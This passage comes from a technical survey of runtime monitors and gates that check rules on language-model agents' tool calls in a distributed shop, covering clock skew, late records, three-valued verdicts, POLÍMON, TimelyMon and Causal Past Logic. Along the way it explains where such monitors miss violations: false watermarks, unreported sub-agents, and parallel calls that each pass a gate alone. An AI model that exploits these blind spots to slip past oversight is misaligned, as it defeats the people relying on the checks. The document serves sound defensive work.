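If the solver finds no bad state, the verdict "satisfied" is sound. If it finds one, the condition is possibly true, but some complete orders may still avoid the bad states. The monitor has to check whether such an order exists to distinguish "violated" from "inconclusive".

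### Filtering out the harmless periods

Most of a working system's activity contains no possible violation, so running a solver on all of it wastes computation. *Efficient Two-Layered Monitor for Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems* (Tekken Valapil, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) puts a filter that takes little computation in front of the solver. The filter treats every state as if it lasted ε longer than reported and looks for overlaps. If ε is 10 in the example of the shared resource, the filter extends process 1's use from 50 to 60, which overlaps with process 2's.

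The filter ignores messages, so it raises this alarm even if the message at 51 rules out an overlap, but it misses no real possibility. The monitor runs the solver, which does take messages into account, only on the periods the filter flagged. The combination is as accurate as the solver alone. It works for conjunctive conditions, sums above or below a limit, and comparisons between two values.

The team tested the filter on a program with time slots and occasional overruns. In one setting with ten processes, the solver alone took 81 seconds. With the filter, the total was 3.1 seconds, including 2 seconds for the filter itself. Across all settings, the filter cut the running time by 90% on average and never by less than 85%.

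To reduce the number of false alarms, a developer can extend each state by less than ε, at the risk of missing violations. A separate test measured this trade-off for the filter alone. It used ten simulated processes and a conjunctive condition that could have been true on 71 occasions:

| Extension | Alarms | Correct alarms | Share of the 71 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 ε | 15 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.5 ε | 572 | 44 | 62% |
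| 0.75 ε | 2,827 | 71 | 100% |
| ε | 5,651 | 71 | 100% |

With the full extension, almost 99% of the alarms were false. The filter is useful only because the solver checks its alarms and because alarms are rare in a program that mostly works. The 2020 paper argues that a program with very many violations needs more testing before anybody monitors it at runtime. Alarms could be more frequent in an agent system. If the payments agent regularly issues a refund within 200 ms of an approval, and nobody records the message between the agents, the filter will flag a large share of normal refunds.

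### Rules with deadlines

Both of these monitors look for a bad state at a single moment. Ganguly and colleagues, who monitor transactions across several blockchains, instead check whole formulas of metric temporal logic. Their solver chooses a sequence of consistent cuts that grows by one event at a time, and assigns each event a time within the range the skew bound allows. The times cannot decrease along the sequence. The solver searches for one choice that satisfies the formula and one that violates it, so the monitor can distinguish all three verdicts.

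To keep each problem small, the monitor divides the trace into segments and rewrites the formula after each one. Suppose a rule gives the shop 60 seconds to answer a customer's request, and the first segment ends 20 seconds after the request with no answer. The monitor then has to check whether an answer comes within the next 40 seconds. If clock error makes the elapsed time uncertain, the time left could have several values, such as 39.9 and 40.1 seconds, and the monitor has to keep a formula for each. In one of the paper's examples, a deadline of eight time units leaves either three or four units after the first segment. The next segment satisfies the formula with four units left but violates the one with three. Each segment also includes events from the interval of length ε just before it, because these may be concurrent with its own events.

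The team measured the running time on three standard models: trains sharing a bridge, processes competing for a resource, and people exchanging secrets. Most tests used two processes, ten events per second in each, and a skew bound of 15 ms. Running time grew exponentially with the event rate and with the skew bound, so more precise clocks make a monitor faster as well as more likely to reach a definite verdict. Using more segments reduced the running time until the time spent setting up each solver problem outweighed the gain.

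They also ran swap and auction programs on simulated blockchains, deliberately skipping or delaying steps, and produced 1,024, 4,096 and 3,888 logs for three protocols. The deadlines were multiples of 500 ms. When the skew bound approached or exceeded the basic deadline, the same log could yield both "satisfied" and "violated". Ganguly and colleagues advise designers to avoid deadlines close to the skew bound. R2's 60-second limit avoids this problem, but a rule that a refund must follow its approval within 200 ms would almost always be inconclusive with the shop's clocks.

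The same idea works for quantities. *Stream-based Decentralized Runtime Verification* (Ganguly and Bonakdarpour, 2023) calculates a set of possible values where an ordinary monitor would calculate one, and divides the work among several monitors that each see part of the data. If x could be 3 or 5 and y could be 1 or 3 at the same moment, their sum could be 4, 6 or 8. For R3, such a monitor might find that there were either two or three refunds in the last ten seconds, and its verdict would be "inconclusive".

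### Trading precision for speed

Bonakdarpour, Momtaz and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Distributed Monitoring under Partial Synchrony*, avoid the solver by considering more behaviours than could have happened. They write their rules in signal temporal logic, which describes values that change over time, such as an account balance or whether an order has been approved.

The monitor gives every change an uncertainty region around its timestamp and splits time into segments at the points where these regions begin and end. With a clock error of 100 ms, the approval of order 17 took effect between 150 and 350 ms after 12:00:00, and the refund between 300 and 500 ms. The first two segments run from 150 to 300 ms and from 300 to 350 ms. For each segment, the monitor lists the sequences of values that each signal could have taken. If 0 means "not approved" and 1 means "approved", the approval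 signal's possible sequences are 0 or 01 in the first segment and 01 or 1 in the second.

It then combines the lists without checking that the choices fit together. It may choose 01 in both segments, as if somebody had approved the order, withdrawn the approval and approved it again. The combinations include every real possibility, so the monitor can soundly report "satisfied" if they all satisfy the rule and "violated" if they all violate it. However, the impossible combinations lead to more inconclusive verdicts. For example, this monitor would be inconclusive about the rule that an approval, once given, stays in force, although every compatible order of events for order 17 satisfies it.

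Bonakdarpour and colleagues compared the approximate method with an exact, solver-based monitor on random traces, using six formulas and 100 traces for each setting. Where the exact monitor finished in time, the approximate one was between 2,320 and 397,000 times faster and took less than 1.4 ms on average. The exact monitor was slower partly because it was written in Python and the team's changes had made it slower than the original version.

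For the four formulas without time limits, the approximate monitor was seldom inconclusive in most settings when the exact monitor reached a definite verdict. But many of the random traces were easy, because the first or last values alone decided the verdict. On the remaining traces, the approximate monitor was inconclusive in 47% to 54% of the cases where the exact monitor was not. It did worse with time limits. On a formula that required q to follow p in less than one time unit, it missed 7% of the exact monitor's "satisfied" verdicts and 68.9% of its "violated" ones. If rules like R2 behave similarly, the approximate monitor would report most definite violations as "inconclusive".

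The approximation is also not always faster than the exact monitor. In a test with simulated water tanks, where signals took many numerical values, the basic version took up to 50 seconds and was slower than the exact monitor in the largest case. A simplified version that ignored the order of values within each segment took about 2 ms at most, but it works only for rules that don't depend on this order, such as a limit on a sum.

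The approximate monitor's definite verdicts are sound, so it can run first and leave only the inconclusive traces to the exact monitor without changing the final verdicts. The team estimated that this was only 1.27 times faster overall than using the exact monitor alone, because the approximate monitor was inconclusive on 32.9% of the traces, and these accounted for 78.6% of the exact monitor's running time. The filter in the two-layered monitor saved far more time because it cleared most of the activity and left the solver only short periods to examine. A developer should measure how much of the slow analysis a quick first check removes, because the check's own speed is a poor guide to the total running time.

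### Rules that do not depend on the order

For some rules, the monitor needs to check only one order. Two events are independent if the system does not determine their order. A Mazurkiewicz trace is the set of all sequences that can be turned into one another by swapping neighbouring independent events. If such a swap never changes the verdict on a rule, the monitor can evaluate the rule on any one compatible order, and the verdict will hold for all of them.

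The rule "a run contains at most two refunds" has this property, because swapping events does not change the number of refunds. R1 lacks it if an order's approval and refund are independent, as they are for order 22.

If a rule is written as a finite automaton, a developer can check for the property before any agent runs. From every state, the automaton must reach the same state after reading any two independent events in either order. The automaton for R1 fails this test in its waiting state, because the state it reaches depends on whether it reads the approval or the refund first.

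The result depends on which events count as independent. If the host always waits for an approval to return before it dispatches the refund, the approval and refund for the same order are never independent. R1 then passes the test, even if the approvals and refunds of different orders overlap. Changing how the host runs its calls can therefore make a rule easier to check, even when the rule and the monitor stay the same.

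In *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems*, Leucker (2025) starts from a logic whose formulas describe the partial order itself instead of one sequence. He gives this logic three truth values and shows how to construct a monitor from a formula. The monitor reads the events in one sequence, but its verdict on the execution so far (correct, incorrect or inconclusive) is the same for every sequence that the partial order allows. An inconclusive verdict therefore means that the result depends on events still to come, not on the order of past independent events.

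Such a logic does not recover the missing order of events. Instead, the rule's author uses it to ask a question that can be answered from the partial order, such as whether every refund has an approval of the same order in its causal past. For order 23, the answer is a definite no if the two services' timestamps are the only evidence, even though the approval did come first. This stricter rule resembles the earlier one that agents must act on approvals they know about, but it would also count a missing link in the records as a violation.

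### What a sample of orders can show

If a rule depends on the order of events and an exact check takes too long, a monitor can check a sample of the compatible orders. It builds each one by repeatedly picking an event whose predecessors it has already placed. One violating order in the sample proves that a violation was possible and gives an engineer a sequence to examine. If the sample also contains a satisfying order, "inconclusive" is the correct verdict.

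But a sample without violations does not prove that none exists. Tekken Valapil and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that the sequence a monitor observes may comply with a specification while another sequence, equally consistent with the evidence, breaks it. Suppose the three agents, with four events each, break a rule only if the first agent finishes before the second begins and the second finishes before the third begins. Just one of the 34,650 orders does this. A thousand orders drawn uniformly at random would have less than a 3% chance of including it. Likewise, a sample in which every order violates the rule can't justify the verdict "violated", because one of the remaining orders may satisfy it.

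Choosing the orders deliberately works better than drawing them at random. For R1, a monitor can check, for each refund, an order that places the refund as early as its causal past permits. If an approval still comes before the refund in that order, one does in every compatible order. Checking one such order per refund is therefore enough for a sound "satisfied" verdict, whereas a random sample would be enough only if it happened to cover all the orders.

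## Reaching verdicts from late and missing records

Checking every compatible order works once all the records have arrived. A monitor that runs alongside the agents has to give verdicts earlier, when some records are still in transit and others may never arrive.

A late record may arrive if the monitor waits, but waiting does not reduce the clock error that makes an event's true time uncertain. This section treats the two problems separately and assumes for now that every timestamp is exact.

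### Waiting for records or processing them on arrival

A monitor can hold each record until a fixed time after its timestamp, sort the records that have arrived, and evaluate them in order. Alternatively, it can process each record on arrival, give any verdict that the records so far determine, and leave the others open. A later record may settle an open verdict, but it never changes a definite one.

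Suppose somebody approves order 27 at 12:10:00, and the refund takes effect at 12:10:30. The refund's record arrives half a second later. One monitor holds records back for 10 seconds and discards any that take longer to arrive. The other processes them on arrival. Their verdicts on R2, which requires an approval from the last 60 seconds, depend on the approval's record:

| Approval's record | Held back for 10 s | Processed on arrival |
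|---|---|---|
| Arrives after 1 s | satisfied at 12:10:40 | satisfied at 12:10:30.5 |
| Arrives after 12 s | violated at 12:10:40 (wrong) | satisfied at 12:10:30.5 |
| Arrives after 45 s | violated at 12:10:40 (wrong) | inconclusive until 12:10:45, then satisfied |
| Never arrives | violated at 12:10:40 (wrong) | inconclusive |
| Does not exist, because nobody approved the order | violated at 12:10:40 | violated once the monitor has proof that no record is missing |

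Holding records for 10 seconds delays every verdict by that long, and a verdict is wrong whenever a relevant record takes longer to arrive. If one record in 1,000 is that late, a shop with 5,000 refunds a day will get about five false alarms a day from late approvals. It will also fail to check about five refunds a day because the refund records arrive too late. Waiting 60 seconds would reduce both errors, but each alarm would then come a minute after the refund was paid.

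Some channels have no useful limit on delay. *What can we monitor over unreliable channels?* (Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister, 2021) gives the example of a Mars rover whose data reach the ground out of order, with some low-priority messages arriving days after the rover sent them.

Basin and colleagues object to buffering because it can delay the report of a violation that the monitor could already detect. R3 allows at most two refunds in 10 seconds. If the records of three refunds within 10 seconds have arrived, no missing record can make the shop compliant, so there is no reason to wait.

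If a monitor processes records as they arrive, a verdict may stay open indefinitely, and the monitor has to store everything that an open verdict depends on.

### Three truth values

To process records on arrival, Basin and colleagues evaluate formulas with three truth values: true, false and unknown. They combine the values by the rules of strong Kleene logic, named after the logician Stephen Kleene:

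| p | q | NOT p | p AND q | p OR q | p IMPLIES q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | false | true | false |
| true | unknown | false | unknown | true | unknown |
| false | true | true | false | true | true |
| false | false | true | false | false | true |
| false | unknown | true | false | unknown | true |
| unknown | true | unknown | unknown | true | true |
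| unknown | false | unknown | false | unknown | unknown |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

A result is definite only if the known input is enough to decide it. For example, "true OR unknown" is true whatever the second value turns out to be. Replacing an unknown input with true or false can therefore make an unknown result definite, but it cannot change a definite result. This property, called monotonicity, is why definite verdicts do not change when later records arrive.

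The monitor also has to represent the periods for which records may still be missing. It starts with one knowledge gap covering all of time. When a record arrives with timestamp t, the monitor splits the gap containing t into the time before t, the event at t, and the time after t. When it gets proof that no further event occurred during a gap, it deletes the gap. The last gap, which covers the future, always remains.

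ONCE is in effect a long OR over the events in its time window. For the refund of order 27, "ONCE[0 s, 60 s] approve(27)" is true if at least one event between 12:09:30 and 12:10:30 approved the order. One record of an approval makes it true, even if other records are missing. It is false only if every part of the OR is false. Any gap that overlaps those 60 seconds makes a part "unknown", so the monitor can conclude that no approval occurred only with proof that the record of the whole minute is complete.

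A missing record can affect verdicts for as long as the rule's time window lasts. If a record from 09:00 never arrives, it can affect R2 only for refunds in the next 60 seconds. R1 accepts an approval of any age, so the missing record might be the approval for any later refund, and the monitor could not report a violation of R1 for the rest of the run.

For other rules, the monitor needs complete records to reach the opposite verdict. Three refunds prove a violation of R3, but "satisfied" requires proof that no refund is missing. The monitor also needs a complete record before it can report that a revocable permission, such as "(NOT revoke) SINCE approve", is in force, because the record of a revocation may arrive late. A developer can work out from the formula which services must prove that their records are complete, and for which period.

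Soundness again means that a definite verdict must be right however later records fill the gaps. The stronger kind of completeness requires a definite verdict as soon as every way of filling the gaps would lead to the same result. The weaker kind, which Basin and colleagues prove for their algorithms, requires one as soon as the three-valued rules produce it.

The two kinds differ because the three-valued rules treat each unknown separately. If p is unknown, so is "p OR NOT p", even though it is true whether p is true or false. Basin and colleagues give a temporal example, "ALWAYS (p AND EVENTUALLY NOT p)". No trace can satisfy it, because p would have to always hold and also fail at some point. A monitor with the stronger guarantee would report the violation at the start, whereas theirs waits for an event where p is false. They accept this delay because the stronger guarantee would require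 the monitor to decide whether any given formula can be satisfied, which no algorithm can do for every formula of metric temporal logic.

### The ticket example

POLÍMON is a monitoring tool from NEC Laboratories Europe that implements this approach. Klaedtke (2024), in *POLÍMON*, demonstrates it on a system whose agents issue tickets. After issuing a ticket, an agent must let more than 100 ms pass before issuing another. In the notation used for the shop's rules, this is:

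```
ALWAYS FORALL a, n. ticket(a, n) IMPLIES
    NOT EVENTUALLY(0 ms, 100 ms] EXISTS m. ticket(a, m)
```

Here a is an agent, and n and m are ticket numbers. POLÍMON's own logic uses a "freeze" operator instead of FORALL and EXISTS. The operator stores a value from the current event, such as the agent's name, so that the formula can compare it with later events.

One component reports all the tickets and numbers its events. The table lists the six messages in their order of arrival, with times in milliseconds after the first ticket:

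| Event number | Time | Agent | Verdicts when the message arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Alice | none |
| 2 | 92 | Bob | none |
| 3 | 155 | Charlie | event 1 satisfied |
| 5 | 180 | Bob | event 2 violated |
| 6 | 503 | Charlie | event 5 satisfied |
| 4 | 167 | Charlie | event 4 satisfied, event 3 violated |

After the first two messages, Alice could still issue another ticket within her 100 ms, so POLÍMON gives no verdict yet. Event 3, the next in sequence, occurred at 155 ms. No earlier events are missing, and Alice issued no second ticket, so event 1 complied with the rule.

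Event 5 arrives before event 4, which leaves a gap between 155 and 180 ms. POLÍMON can still report that event 2 broke the rule, because Bob issued his tickets 88 ms apart and nothing in the gap could change that.

Event 6 settles the verdict on event 5. The two events are numbered consecutively, so nothing happened between 180 and 503 ms, and Bob issued no further ticket in that time. POLÍMON still withholds its verdict on Charlie's ticket at 155 ms. No second ticket from Charlie has appeared in the 100 ms after it, but the missing event 4 falls within that period and could be one.

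Event 4 then turns out to be another ticket from Charlie, only 12 ms after event 3. A monitor that had ignored the gap would have wrongly reported event 3 as compliant. POLÍMON now reports the violation and also finds that event 4 complied, because Charlie's next ticket came 336 ms later. The verdict on event 6 remains open because Charlie could issue another ticket before 603 ms.

Buffering would have done worse here. Event 4 arrived after event 6, so its record took at least 336 ms to arrive. A monitor that held records for 100 ms and discarded late ones would have missed Charlie's violation. One that held them for 400 ms would have found it, but would have reported Bob's violation no earlier than 580 ms, instead of when event 5 arrived.

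### Closing gaps with sequence numbers and watermarks

A monitor can use sequence numbers to prove that a gap is empty only when the next event arrives. Suppose the approval service records its event 57 at 12:09:00 and event 58 at 12:25:00. If somebody refunds an unapproved order at 12:10:30, the monitor cannot report a violation of R2 until 12:25, because until then an approval might still be in transit.

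Basin and colleagues solve this with "alive" messages, which a component sends when it has done nothing for a while. Each contains the component's name, the time and its latest sequence number. If the approval service reports at 12:10:31 that its latest number is still 57, and the monitor has event 57, no approval up to that time can be missing. If the latest number is 58, the monitor is missing a record. With one alive message per second, the monitor would report an unapproved refund about a second late, plus the message's delivery time.

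In a system with several components, the monitor needs this evidence from all of them. For each gap, the algorithm keeps a list of the components that might still report an event there, and it deletes the gap only when the list is empty. If the same monitor also watches the shop's notes service, an hour without messages from that service could delay a verdict on R2, even though the service never records approvals. Alive messages from the notes service would prevent this, as would a separate monitor for R2 that receives events only from the approval and payment services.

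POLÍMON can use watermarks instead of sequence numbers. A watermark for 12:10:31 is a claim that no more events with timestamps up to 12:10:31 will arrive, so the monitor deletes every gap before that time. Watermarks suit sources that don't number their events, but without numbers the monitor can't check the claim. If a watermark is based only on a developer's guess about the longest possible delay, it carries the same risk as a buffer.

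Suppose the record of order 27's approval is stuck in a queue, and the monitor receives a watermark for 12:10:31 at 12:10:32. It concludes that nobody approved the order and reports "violated". The record then arrives at 12:10:45. The three-valued rules cannot prevent this error, because their guarantee assumes that deleted gaps were empty. The monitor can either discard the late record and let the false alarm stand, or accept it and withdraw a verdict it gave as final.

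With R3, a false watermark hides violations instead. If the record of a third refund is late, the monitor counts only two refunds in a period that the watermark marks as complete, and reports "satisfied". A developer should log every record that arrives behind a watermark, along with the verdicts that relied on that watermark, because those verdicts are no longer sound, even if some are correct.

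Sequence numbers can also mislead a monitor if a component restarts and begins numbering again at 1. Basin and colleagues recommend that each component save its number to disk and, if it crashes while saving, add one to the number it recovers. This may skip a number and leave a gap that never closes, but the verdicts stay sound. A monitor that crashes can restart with no records and then replay saved messages in any order.

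All these methods depend on the monitor having a full list of components. If a host starts sub-agents or new copies of the payment service during a run, the list becomes incomplete, and the monitor may treat a period as complete while an unlisted component still has events to report. Basin and colleagues suggest that a new component register with the monitor and wait for confirmation before starting work.

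### The algorithms and their speed

*Failure-aware Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zalinescu, 2015) presented the first version of the algorithm, for formulas without data. Their 2017 paper, *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams*, added the freeze operator. The monitor stores the formula as a graph, with a node for each part of the formula at each event and each gap. A new record splits the nodes of the gap it falls into. The monitor then passes new truth values up from the parts of the formula to the whole, and reports a verdict when the whole formula has a definite value.

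This takes much more computing resources when events carry data, because the monitor needs separate nodes for different customers or order numbers. In their 2019 tests, Basin and colleagues used artificial banking logs that each covered 60 seconds. One rule required a report within three seconds of any transaction above $2,000. At 100 events per second, the prototype processed a log for this rule in under a second when the events arrived in order, and in about two seconds when they were the most disordered tested. For two rules with more complex conditions, running times rose rapidly with disorder, and memory use reached almost 1 GB.

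The prototype could handle hundreds of events per second on rules with data and several thousand on rules without. MonPoly, which requires ordered input, was up to about 1,000 times faster on the rules with data.

POLÍMON is often five to ten times faster than the prototype. In a test with 200 events per second arriving out of order, each stage took less than 10 microseconds for almost every event when the rule had no data. For the hardest rule with data, the stage that computes verdicts took about 1 ms for most events. Fifty agents that each make one tool call per second, with four events per call, would produce 200 events per second, so this would be fast enough for many agent systems. Klaedtke acknowledges that complex rules with data could still become a bottleneck.

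POLÍMON allows only one event per timestamp and one value per field in each event. It could not read the earlier log entry that recorded approvals of orders 19, 20 and 21 at the same position, so a developer would have to give the three approvals different timestamps.

*TimelyMon*, by Reese, Castro G. Silva and Traytel, presents a monitor that avoids this restriction. It supports metric first-order temporal logic, the language of the shop's rules. The monitor turns each operator of the formula into a small processing unit, and several workers can run these units in parallel. Each unit passes on a result as soon as it finds one. For example, a unit for "p SINCE q" that has received q at position 2 and p at positions 3 and 4 can report a result for position 4, even if position 1 is still missing.

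Negation is the exception, because for "p AND NOT q" the unit must wait until it has received every result for q at that position. The formula that finds violations of R1, "refund(o) AND NOT ONCE approve(o)", has this form, so TimelyMon would have to wait for complete records before reporting an unapproved refund. It could list compliant refunds immediately with "refund(o) AND ONCE approve(o)". As with the three truth values, the difference comes from the rule, so a faster tool cannot remove it.

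Reese and colleagues tested TimelyMon on artificial traces of 50 to 500 positions with 1,000 events each. Its verdicts matched those of MonPoly and VeriMon. On ordered input with one worker, its running time grew faster with trace length than MonPoly's but more slowly than VeriMon's. A second worker cut the time by almost 40% in a test where some events were late. TimelyMon performed worst when the team shuffled all the events at random, which is far more disorder than a working system is likely to produce. On one rule, it was on average 247 results ahead of MonPoly while reading the same ordered trace.

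The team also ran TimelyMon for about 13 minutes on Wikipedia's live stream of changes, searching for accounts that made five edits in quick succession but had no bot label. This stream is slightly out of order and has no watermarks, so a monitor that sorts its input could not determine how long to wait. TimelyMon produced results continuously and used at most 54 MB of memory. The rule has no negated part that would require waiting, so the test does not show how the tool would perform with a rule like R1 on such a stream.

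TimelyMon requires every event to carry its true position in the trace. A single host can number its events this way, but two services can't do so without a shared counter, because neither has a count of the other's events.

### Rules that survive an unreliable channel

Kauffman and colleagues ask which rules a monitor can still check when a developer has to use a channel that loses or reorders records and offers no sequence numbers or watermarks. They describe each fault, such as the loss of a record, as a change to the trace. A rule is immune to a fault if the fault cannot affect its verdict. If a rule is not immune, one of its verdicts may still be trustworthy, meaning guaranteed to be correct despite the fault.

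Reordering records does not affect the verdict on the rule "a run contains at most two refunds". Losing records can hide a violation of this rule, but a "violated" verdict is still trustworthy because lost records cannot turn two refunds into three. For R1, neither verdict is trustworthy when records may be lost. If the approval's record is lost, the monitor reports a false violation, and if the refund's record is lost, it misses a real one.

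Kauffman and colleagues prove that a rule immune to one occurrence of a fault is immune to any number. For example, if removing one record never changes the verdict on any trace, then removing a second record from the shortened trace doesn't change it either. A test for immunity therefore only has to consider single faults, and they give an algorithm for it. In *Runtime Verification of LTL on Lossy Traces*, Joshi, Tchamgoue and Fischmeister also present a test that developers can run in advance to find out whether a monitor can soundly check a given formula on a trace with losses.

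Kauffman and colleagues conclude that many of the most common properties can be monitored over unreliable channels. This helps the shop less, because its central rule depends on both the order and the presence of two records. A developer can sometimes make such a rule more robust by rewriting it. If every refund's record must contain a valid number from the approval service, the monitor can judge each refund from a single record. Losing the approval's record then no longer causes a false alarm, although losing the refund's record would still hide any violation.

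### Does a wall clock suffice for parallel calls?

POLÍMON sorts events by their timestamps and treats that order as the true one. Klaedtke acknowledges that this is a strong requirement for a distributed system, but argues that the alternative, a partial order, can have exponentially many interleavings, which makes checking much harder. He also considers clocks synchronised by the Network Time Protocol (NTP) good enough in practice unless events occur at very high rates, such as within a few microseconds of each other.

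The argument about computation is right for arbitrary rules but weaker for simple ones, since a monitor can check R1 against a partial order without listing the interleavings. The argument about clocks seems to overstate their accuracy. Basin and colleagues cite an accuracy of one millisecond for NTP on a local network, which is not enough to order events that occur 50 microseconds apart on two machines. They also acknowledge that their monitor's conclusions might be valid only for the timestamps it receives. For order 24, whose refund really came first, POLÍMON would report "satisfied" because the approval has the earlier timestamp.

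Still, wall-clock order is adequate for many rules. If a person approves a refund and an agent issues it five seconds later, an error of 100 ms per clock does not change their order. For cases closer to the limit, a developer can give POLÍMON a looser and a stricter formula that allow for the clock error.

A host can timestamp a tool call's dispatch and return but not its effect, so better clocks cannot establish the order in which parallel calls take effect. Even with a perfect clock, the two calls for order 22 would overlap for 110 ms, and sorting them by dispatch or return time would still hide the violation.

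If both services record when their calls take effect, each effect becomes a single moment again, and Klaedtke's argument applies. The two effects of order 22 were 30 ms apart, so a monitor would detect the violation with clocks accurate to one millisecond but not with clocks that have an error of 100 ms.

If only the host keeps records, a developer can still use POLÍMON by treating each dispatch and each return as a separate event and checking two formulas:

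```
Strict:  ALWAYS FORALL o. refund_sent(o) IMPLIES ONCE approve_returned(o)
Loose:   ALWAYS FORALL o. refund_returned(o) IMPLIES ONCE approve_sent(o)
```

If each call takes effect before it returns, a refund that passes the strict formula complied with R1, and one that fails the loose formula broke it. Order 22 fails the strict formula but passes the loose one, so its verdict is "inconclusive". All four events come from one host, so their order is certain. The formulas account for the uncertainty about when the calls took effect.

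If the host dispatches both calls in the same turn, they will usually overlap, and the verdict will stay inconclusive even after every record has arrived.

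## Deciding whether a call may run

An inconclusive audit of order 22 can be reopened when there is more evidence, but a gate has to decide before the host dispatches the refund. The gate can hold the call for a while, but this also makes the agent wait, and some of the records an auditor would use do not exist yet because the events they describe have not happened.

A gate can therefore use only the information that has reached it when it decides. For order 23, the approval took effect 100 ms before the refund, so an auditor with exact timestamps from both services would find that the shop followed R1. But if no message about the approval had reached the payments agent's host when it dispatched the refund, a gate on that host would have had no evidence of an approval.

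The gate also has the advantage of controlling when the refund starts. It can delay the refund until the approval has returned, which ensures that R1 holds whatever the clocks show.

### Causal Past Logic

Causal Past Logic (CPL) is a temporal logic for conditions that depend only on events in the causal past of a decision. It extends ZipperGen, an open-source Python framework for coordinating language-model agents. A developer writes one program for the whole workflow, and ZipperGen derives each agent's program from it. Where the workflow branches or loops, one agent makes the decision by testing a guard, which is a condition written in CPL.

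CPL describes a run as a message sequence chart. Each agent or service has a vertical lifeline that shows its events in order from top to bottom. An arrow connects the sending of each message to its receipt. The lifelines and arrows together give Lamport's happened-before relation. The chart has no common time axis, so the relative height of two events on different lifelines has no meaning.

Besides AND, OR and NOT, the logic has these operators:

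- PREVIOUS p is true if p was true at the same agent's previous event. It is false at the agent's first event.
- p SINCE q has its usual meaning, but covers only one agent's own events.
- @B(p) is true if p was true at the latest event of agent B in the causal past of the current event. It is false if there is no such event.
- @B.x is the value that the variable x had at that latest event of B.

A rule writer can misread the word "latest" in the third definition. In the record of order 17, P dispatched the refund at P3, and the latest event of the approval service A in P3's causal past was A3, which sent the result. The approval took effect one event earlier, at A2. The guard "@A(approve(17))" is therefore false at P3, although the approval is in P3's causal past. The guard "@A(ONCE approve(17))" is true, because ONCE covers all of A's events up to A3. CPL can express ONCE p as "true SINCE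 p".

To evaluate such guards without a central log, each process keeps a vector clock and two tables. One table holds the truth value of every part of every formula at the latest known event of each process. The other holds the variables that guards on other agents may need. At each event, a process does the following:

1. If the event is the receipt of a message, the process compares the message's vector with its own. For every process whose entry is larger in the message, it copies that process's rows from the message's tables. It then merges the vectors.
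2. It saves the truth values from its own previous event.
3. It adds 1 to its own vector entry and updates its variables.
4. It evaluates every part of every formula, starting with the smallest parts. For PREVIOUS p it reads the saved value of p. It makes "p SINCE q" true if q is true now, or if p is true now and the saved value of "p SINCE q" was true. For @B(p) it reads the table.
5. It stores the results in its own row. If the event sends a message, it attaches the vector and both tables.

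The value computed at each event is provably the formula's truth value at that event in the chart. The main step of the proof covers the case where P receives a message from S. Every event of A in P's causal past was then either there already or in S's causal past when S sent the message. Each of these two groups begins with A's first event and has no gaps, so one contains the other, and the larger one ends with A's latest event in P's causal past. P therefore needs S's rows for A only if S's count of A's events is higher, which is exactly when the algorithm copies them. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the argument.

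The proof covers the algorithm but can't show that a guard expresses the right policy or that every service passes the tables on. The tables also make messages longer. With 1,000 processes and ten formula parts, each message carries up to 10,000 truth values in addition to the vector. CPL has no operators for elapsed time or counting, so guards for R2 and R3 would have to compare stored clock readings or counters.

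There is less evidence from practice. The first published account of CPL left evaluation on realistic agent workflows to future work. The current version includes public experiments but still leaves the study of more workflows for later.

### A failure report in transit

Code review shows what it means to decide from the causal past. A tester, T, runs tests on a proposed change, and a committer, C, decides whether to merge it. The committer's guard requires that the latest known test result is a pass and that it concerns the same version of the change:

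```
@T.passed = true AND @T.candidate = candidate
```

Suppose the tests of version 7 pass, but a repeat run fails shortly before the committer decides. Times are in milliseconds on a perfect clock:

| Event | Step | Time | Vector (T, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | The tests pass | 100 | (1, 0) |
| T2 | T sends "passed" | 105 | (2, 0) |
| C1 | C receives "passed" | 130 | (2, 1) |
| T3 | The repeat run fails | 200 | (3, 0) |
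| T4 | T sends "failed" | 205 | (4, 0) |
| C2 | C decides on the merge | 220 | (2, 2) |
| C3 | C receives "failed" | 240 | (4, 3) |

The vector at C2 has a 2 for the tester, so the committer's table describes T2, where the result was a pass. The guard allows the merge. A monitor that reads a log sorted by sending time would find the failure at 205 before the decision at 220, and would block the merge.

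The two answers differ because the guard and the log monitor apply different rules. The guard checks whether the committer acted correctly on the messages it had received, and the committer did. The log monitor checks whether a failure existed anywhere at the time of the merge. Somebody who cares about the quality of the merged code will prefer the log monitor's rule and may object that the guard let a faulty change through.

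The committer cannot act on a message before it arrives, so a stricter policy needs extra synchronisation in the workflow itself. The committer could ask the tester for its current result and wait for the answer. If a message takes 25 ms each way, a question sent at 220 ms would get the answer "failed" at 270 ms. A new failure could still occur after the tester answers and before the merge takes effect. To prevent this, the tester would have to wait to start any new run until the committer reports that it has finished.

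This reply is convincing, because a better formula cannot supply a missing message. But a developer has to notice that the policy is stricter than the guard, since "Merge only if the tests pass" could describe either. The same choice arises for refunds when somebody may revoke an approval. The guard "@A((NOT revoke(17)) SINCE approve(17))" is true at P3 even if the approval service recorded a revocation a moment earlier and the message has not yet arrived.

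### Parallel calls that pass separately

A gate can also make a wrong decision when no message is late. For orders 19 to 21, the payments agent's model requests three refunds in one turn. Suppose the gate checks each request against the refunds that took effect in the last ten seconds. There are none, so each refund alone would raise the count to one, which is within R3's limit of two. The gate allows all three requests, the host runs them together, and the shop breaks R3.

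Each check would have been correct if the other two refunds had not existed. The error arises because the host can check another call after permitting one but before adding it to the history. Agent-C and ContrAgent give each call a position in a single sequence, but this prevents the error only if the host adds every permitted call to the sequence before it checks the next one.

One remedy is to run the calls one after another and check each against the results of those before it. The gate then has a complete history, but the agent loses the speed of parallel calls. If each call takes 800 ms, three calls take 2.4 seconds instead of 0.8.

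Alternatively, the gate can decide on the calls one at a time but let them run in parallel. It counts each refund as soon as it permits it, so the refund for order 19 brings the count to one, the refund for order 20 brings it to two, and the gate refuses the third, for order 21. The decisions take very little time. But if a permitted refund fails, the gate has refused order 21 because of a refund that never happened.

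A reservation avoids this waste. Under R3, the gate has two places, and each permitted refund reserves one. If the payment service confirms that a refund failed, the gate releases its place to a waiting call. Developers of booking and payment services use a similar pattern called Try-Confirm-Cancel, in which one request reserves something and a later request confirms or cancels the reservation.

The table compares the remedies when every call, including a failed one, takes 800 ms:

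| Remedy | Three calls, if the limit allowed all | Two-refund limit, no failures | Two-refund limit, order 19 fails |
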